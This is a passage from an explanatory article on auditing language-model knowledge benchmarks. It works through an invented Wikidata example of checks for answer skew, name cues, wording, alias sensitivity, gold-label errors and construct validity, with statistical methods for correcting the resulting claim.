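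Claims about how much a model knows are the most vulnerable to artifacts, because even an artifact that affects every model equally makes the total wrong. The choice of questions alone can change the total. GPT-5.5's 82.6 percent is an average over seven levels, and an eighth level that no model could answer would have lowered it to 72 percent. BeQu's recall figures support only the claim that GPT-5.4, given one particular prompt, listed about 26 percent of the facts extracted from a limited set of pages, and those facts were about fairly well-documented entities.

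## Auditing a benchmark before using its result

Suppose a developer receives a benchmark of 1,000 questions made from Wikidata, along with the claim that a model knows 70 percent of the facts about famous subjects and 40 percent of those about obscure ones. These percentages are the model's scores on the benchmark. Each of the four relations in the benchmark has equal numbers of famous and obscure subjects, so the mix of relations cannot cause the gap.

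| Relation | Famous subjects, correct | Obscure subjects, correct | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 110 of 125 | 85 of 125 | 50% |
| Manufacturer | 105 of 125 | 90 of 125 | 6% |
| City of birth | 80 of 125 | 20 of 125 | 8% |
| Founding year | 55 of 125 | 5 of 125 | 2% |
| All | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | |

Before relying on the claim, the developer can run six checks. The first three need no human labelling and reduce the number of questions the later ones have to cover.

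### Which answers could be guesses?

The first check is to count how often each gold answer occurs in each relation. As a rule of thumb, a majority baseline above a quarter of the model's score is a warning sign. Only citizenship fails this check, because half of its gold answers are "United States" and the model scores 78 percent. The developer should report such a relation separately, or resample it so that every answer is equally common, as Cao and colleagues did for WIKI-UNI.

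The next step is to ask each relation's question without its subject, as in "What country is this person a citizen of?" Saynova and colleagues used stand-ins such as "He", "The organisation" and "The city". A chat model may reply that it can't know, so the prompt should ask for a best guess. All the questions in a relation are now identical, so the model has one default answer. A default that matches many gold answers is a warning sign. In the example, the default for citizenship is "United States", so guessing alone could earn the full 50 percent. If the default were "Canada", the majority baseline would overstate the score from guessing, and the developer should correct the model's score using the share of gold answers that are "Canada".

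A good result on this check does not prove that the benchmark is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed this with a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers added a code word to each sentence, and only the two code words together gave away the answer. A model that received one sentence could not exploit the artifact, but a model that received both easily could. Similarly, a question about citizenship may not suggest an answer until it includes a Korean-sounding name. A bad result doesn't prove that a model is guessing, either. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models often used the rest of the input even when they didn't need it.

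For the third check, the developer replaces each subject with an invented one whose name contains the same clues, such as "Fiat Lumetta" for "Fiat Multipla". Using three invented names per subject makes chance matches less likely, and a search of Wikidata should confirm that none of them belongs to anything real. The developer flags a question if the model gives the real subject's gold answer for at least two of the three names. Flagged questions are set aside and count as neither known nor unknown. In the example, the model had answered all the flagged questions correctly.

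| Relation | Flagged, famous and obscure | Famous, correct among the rest | Obscure, correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 60 and 70 | 50 of 65 (77%) | 15 of 55 (27%) |
| Manufacturer | 70 and 80 | 35 of 55 (64%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| City of birth | 5 and 5 | 75 of 120 (63%) | 15 of 120 (13%) |
| Founding year | 0 and 0 | 55 of 125 (44%) | 5 of 125 (4%) |
| All | 135 and 155 | 215 of 365 (59%) | 45 of 345 (13%) |

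The manufacturer relation had looked safe because its baseline was 6 percent, but 150 of its 250 questions have subject names that hint at the answer. Of the 200 correct answers about obscure subjects, 155 could be guesses. Without the flagged questions, the accuracy gap between famous and obscure subjects grows from 30 to 46 points. Percentages calculated without the flagged questions describe the whole benchmark only if the model knows the flagged facts about as often as the others.

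### Other wordings and other names

In the fourth check, the developer asks each of the remaining 710 questions in five wordings. If the score for one wording is far below the others, the developer reads a few dozen of the replies and drops that wording if it changes the question slightly or leads to answers in the wrong format. Otherwise, the developer reports the average score and the share of facts the model gets right every time. In the example, the average matches the original scores of 215 and 45, and the model is right under all five wordings for 180 famous subjects and 24 obscure ones.

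An audit should also test whether a model's answer depends on which name the question uses for the subject. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a test built from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that send a reader from one name to the article filed under another. It has 14,672 Wikidata facts and 15,888 pairs of questions in which only the subject's name differs. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also named the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when the question used his other name, Pepillo II.

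In an earlier trial with PopQA, changing an entity's name switched Pythia-12B's answer between right and wrong in 23.7 percent of pairs. Across the 13 models in the main study, different spellings did the least harm, while aliases and abbreviations did more. GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model, was not fully consistent either.

Suppose 300 of the developer's remaining subjects have a second accepted name, and using that name in the questions turns 20 right answers wrong and 16 wrong answers right. The number of right answers falls by only 4, so the overall score is sound in this respect. But 12 percent of the individual results changed, which is a reason not to use them as labels for whether the model knows a particular fact.

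### Checking gold answers by hand

The fifth check is to compare the gold answers with independent sources for a random sample of questions at each popularity level. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, two people independently reviewed every triple, checking whether it was true, whether the list of answers was complete and whether each label matched its Wikidata entry.

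The sample should include questions the model got right. Reviewing only its apparent errors is quicker but greatly overestimates the benchmark's error rate. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, two model judges rejected the gold label in 63 to 65 percent of sampled cases where the tested model had chosen a different entity. Those cases provide little evidence about the labels on which the model and the benchmark agree.

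The developer also cannot assume that another benchmark's error rate applies. *UAQFact* (2025), a set of Wikidata questions, reports 7 mislabelled questions in a sample of 900 (0.8 percent). In contrast, the share of film-director facts that passed Li's checks ranged from 67 to 100 percent.

Suppose the developer checks 60 questions at each level and finds 1 wrong gold answer for famous subjects and 6 for obscure ones. The estimate for obscure subjects is 10 percent, but another sample of 60 could easily have contained 3 errors or 10. For a share p of errors in a sample of n, the 95 percent Wilson interval is

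[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.1 and n = 60, the Wilson interval runs from about 5 to 20 percent. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2 to 18 percent. It also gives an interval of zero width when a sample contains no errors, even though the rest of the benchmark may contain some. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Even with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Both recommended methods assume independent questions, so a sample with several questions about the same subject needs a different method.

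For famous subjects, the Wilson interval is 0.3 to 9 percent. The interval for the difference between the two samples runs from about −1 to 19 points, so they don't establish that the gold answers about obscure subjects are worse.

The audit casts doubt on the conclusion if an error rate at the top of the interval would change it. Here it would not, because even if 20 percent of the gold answers about obscure subjects were wrong, the model's corrected score on them would rise only from 13 to about 16 percent. If the conclusion were closer to changing, the developer could check 240 questions per level, which narrows the interval around an estimated error rate of 10 percent to between 7 and 14 percent. If the benchmark's difficulty levels depend on which models answered correctly, the builders also have to recompute those levels after correcting any answer.

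### Regrading with aliases

The last check is to regrade the replies, accepting aliases from Wikidata and names from Wikipedia's redirects. If the score changes by more than a few points, or changes much more at one popularity level than at the others, the original grader may have been measuring style or spelling. Someone should then read the newly accepted replies, since looser matching also lets in wrong answers. The replies about invented subjects need regrading too, or the third check will miss some revealing names.

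In the example, regrading adds 15 correct answers about famous subjects and 10 about obscure ones, and the developer reads all 25 and confirms that they are correct. The totals are now 230 of 365 (63 percent) for famous subjects and 55 of 345 (16 percent) for obscure ones.

When a language model grades the replies, the score needs a further correction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on raw judge scores too often report differences that don't exist, and that this can happen even when the judge agrees closely with people. To correct the score, people also grade a random subset of the replies. If the judge accepts 20 percent of all replies, but accepts 5 points more than people do on the subset, the corrected score is 15 percent. The final interval should include the uncertainty of that 5-point estimate.

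### Examining the artifacts together

Filtering out one artifact leaves the others in place. LAMA-UHN, for instance, has fewer revealing names than LAMA but equally skewed answers. A logistic regression can estimate several influences at once:

log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = aᵣ + bᵣ log vᵢ + cᵣ nᵢ + dᵣ log fᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model answers question i correctly, and vᵢ is the number of page views of its subject. The cue nᵢ is 1 if the subject's name suggests the gold answer and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is the share of the relation's gold answers that match the one for question i. The subscript r means that every effect can differ between relations. A tenfold increase in page views multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 10 to the power bᵣ.

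When a benchmark has many relations, a multilevel regression works better. It treats the relations' effects as draws from a common distribution, which makes the estimates more stable for relations with few questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this kind of model for people's right and wrong answers, with effects that vary by person and by item. Each language model needs its own regression, because Giordano and Razniewski found that popularity mattered much more for some models than for others.

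Across all 1,000 questions in the invented benchmark, the odds of a correct answer are 3.5 times as high for famous subjects as for obscure ones. On the unflagged questions alone, they are 9.6 times as high. The overall ratio is lower because popularity makes no difference when the name gives the answer away, so the regression needs an interaction term between popularity and the name cue. The model also answered every flagged question correctly, so an ordinary fit would push the estimated effect of the cue toward infinity. A penalty on large coefficients or a Bayesian prior keeps the estimate finite.

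Matched pairs are easier to explain and rely on fewer assumptions. The developer pairs a famous subject with an obscure one that has the same relation and the same gold answer, for example two people born in Florence whose names don't suggest it. Suppose that in 100 such pairs the model is right about both subjects in 10, only the famous one in 45, only the obscure one in 5 and neither in 40. Its accuracy is then 55% on the famous subjects and 15% on the obscure ones. Answer skew cannot explain this 40-point difference, because both subjects in a pair have the same answer. Many questions have no match, and the result may not hold for them.

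Neither method can show that rarity in the training text caused the failures if only the company knows what that text was. Page views are a rough substitute for how often an entity appears in it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.335 between page views and how often an entity appears in Wikipedia text, but it used a sample of Wikipedia in which even ESPN appeared just once, so the true correlation may be higher. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to an entity's name, but a name can be probable even if the entity is not well documented.

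When a substitute for training frequency is this rough, a regression usually underestimates the effect of frequency and attributes part of it to other variables, such as the relation. A better count can also change which variable predicts accuracy best. For the *LMEnt* (2025) models, whose training text is known, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer predicted PopQA results better than page views did.

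Another public text collection is not a safe substitute either. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models false statements, such as that an Oregon county has its capital in Taiwan, and recorded whether they repeated the falsehood, gave the answer they had learned or said something else. It also counted each subject's mentions in the Pile, a public collection. For most of the models, subjects were mentioned more often when the model gave its learned answer than in either of the other cases. But for Pythia-1.4B, the only one trained on the Pile, this held only in comparison with cases where the model repeated the falsehood.

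### A causal diagram of prompt-based tests

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, offer a more general account of why wording and names distort scores. They drew a causal diagram with 11 variables. The effect of interest runs from the model M, through the model combined with a prompt (I), to the score E:

M → I → E.

The diagram also contains three backdoor paths, which link the model to its score through a shared cause. In the table, C is the model's training text, L is how people usually word things, P is the prompt, and X is the facts as worded in the test. T is the sample of facts before they are put into words, and Dₐ and D_b are the distributions behind the training text and the test.

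| Source of bias | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prompts | M ← C ← L → P → I → E | BERT-large scores from 3.9 to 65.4 percent on languages spoken, depending on the prompt |
| Preferred names | M ← C ← L → X → E | BERT-large names Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America" |
| Overlap between training text and test | M ← C ← Dₐ → D_b → T → X → E | GPT-2 scores higher on LAMA after more training on LAMA's Wikipedia sentences |

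To block these paths, the researchers average over prompts p and worded facts x:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ P(p, x) P(E | m, r, p, x),

where R is the relation and the sum runs over all combinations of p and x. Nobody can list every prompt and name, so they draw a sample and treat all valid wordings as equally likely.

A test of the correction ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. With LAMA's own prompts and names, the most common ranking of all eight appeared in 25.5 percent of the sets. This fell to 5.5 percent with a random prompt and name each time, and rose to 68.5 percent with the correction. Part of that rise occurs because averaging makes any noisy measurement more stable, so it doesn't show that the ranking is correct. Averaging also can't fix wrong gold answers or answer skew, because every wording of a question has the same gold answer.

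Whether the third path is a bias depends on the claim. BERT-large led GPT-2 medium on LAMA by 16.5 points, but by only 9.4 after both were trained further on the same 99,000 sentences from LAMA's Wikipedia passages. Much of BERT's lead therefore came from its training text, which matters when comparing the two designs, but training on Wikipedia is a legitimate advantage when the question is which model knows more of these facts. The developer's claim is about what one model knows, so only the first two paths are a concern. Averaging over five wordings deals with the first, and repeating the questions with second names tests for the other.

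### Does the score measure knowledge?

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure something other than the ability in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these, 53.4 percent offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

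Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a measurement valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On the causal account, the ability being measured must exist and cause the differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. On the nomological account, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other abilities, and researchers test whether the scores fit that network.

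Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models, because it is hard to say what it would mean for "reasoning" to exist inside one. That argument is weaker for single facts. Whether a stored fact or a clue in the name produced the answer "Fiat" is a causal question, and swapping the name is a direct way to investigate it. The nomological account is more useful for claims about a model's knowledge in general.

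Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a similar test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" are distinct abilities, model rankings should be more alike on two knowledge tests than on a knowledge test and a reasoning test. The researchers found no such difference. Giving each model separate ability scores for a knowledge test and a reasoning test, instead of one shared score, hardly improved predictions of its individual answers. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

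One reason may be that larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 models on a set of mostly reasoning tasks. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation and rose with model size. Kearns then rescaled the scores and added size as a separate variable, which split the variation into factors of 41, 36 and 14 percent, plus two small ones. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size, but rescaling alone produced almost the same split, which weakens the evidence for that explanation.

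Someone who wants to rank models with a Wikidata benchmark can use a check from Desai and colleagues, which subtracts the benchmark's average correlation with other knowledge tests from its average correlation with reasoning tests. A positive result suggests that the benchmark belongs with the reasoning tests. If the invented benchmark had average correlations of 0.78 with reasoning tests and 0.80 with other knowledge tests, the result would be −0.02, too close to zero to separate knowledge from general ability. The other knowledge tests should not all come from Wikidata, because tests with the same artifacts can correlate for that reason alone.

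### The corrected claim

The developer's claim compares one model's scores on two groups of facts, so the ranking problem does not affect it. After regrading, the model scores 63 percent on famous subjects and 16 percent on obscure ones. Dividing these scores by the estimated share of sound gold answers, 59 of 60 for famous subjects and 54 of 60 for obscure ones, gives 64 and 18 percent. Taking both the scores and the error rates at the ends of their 95 percent intervals gives ranges of 58 to 74 percent for famous subjects and 13 to 25 percent for obscure ones.

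The developer can now write: "The model answered correctly for roughly 64 percent of famous subjects and 18 percent of obscure ones, on questions about citizenship, manufacturers, cities of birth and founding years that it could not answer from clues in the name or wording. We do not know how much of the difference comes from how often the subjects appear in its training text."

The model does worse on obscure subjects, as originally claimed, but by a larger margin. A developer who used the original result to decide which subjects need a document search would still have picked the right group, but would have expected more than twice as many correct answers about obscure subjects as the model can give without a clue to the answer.
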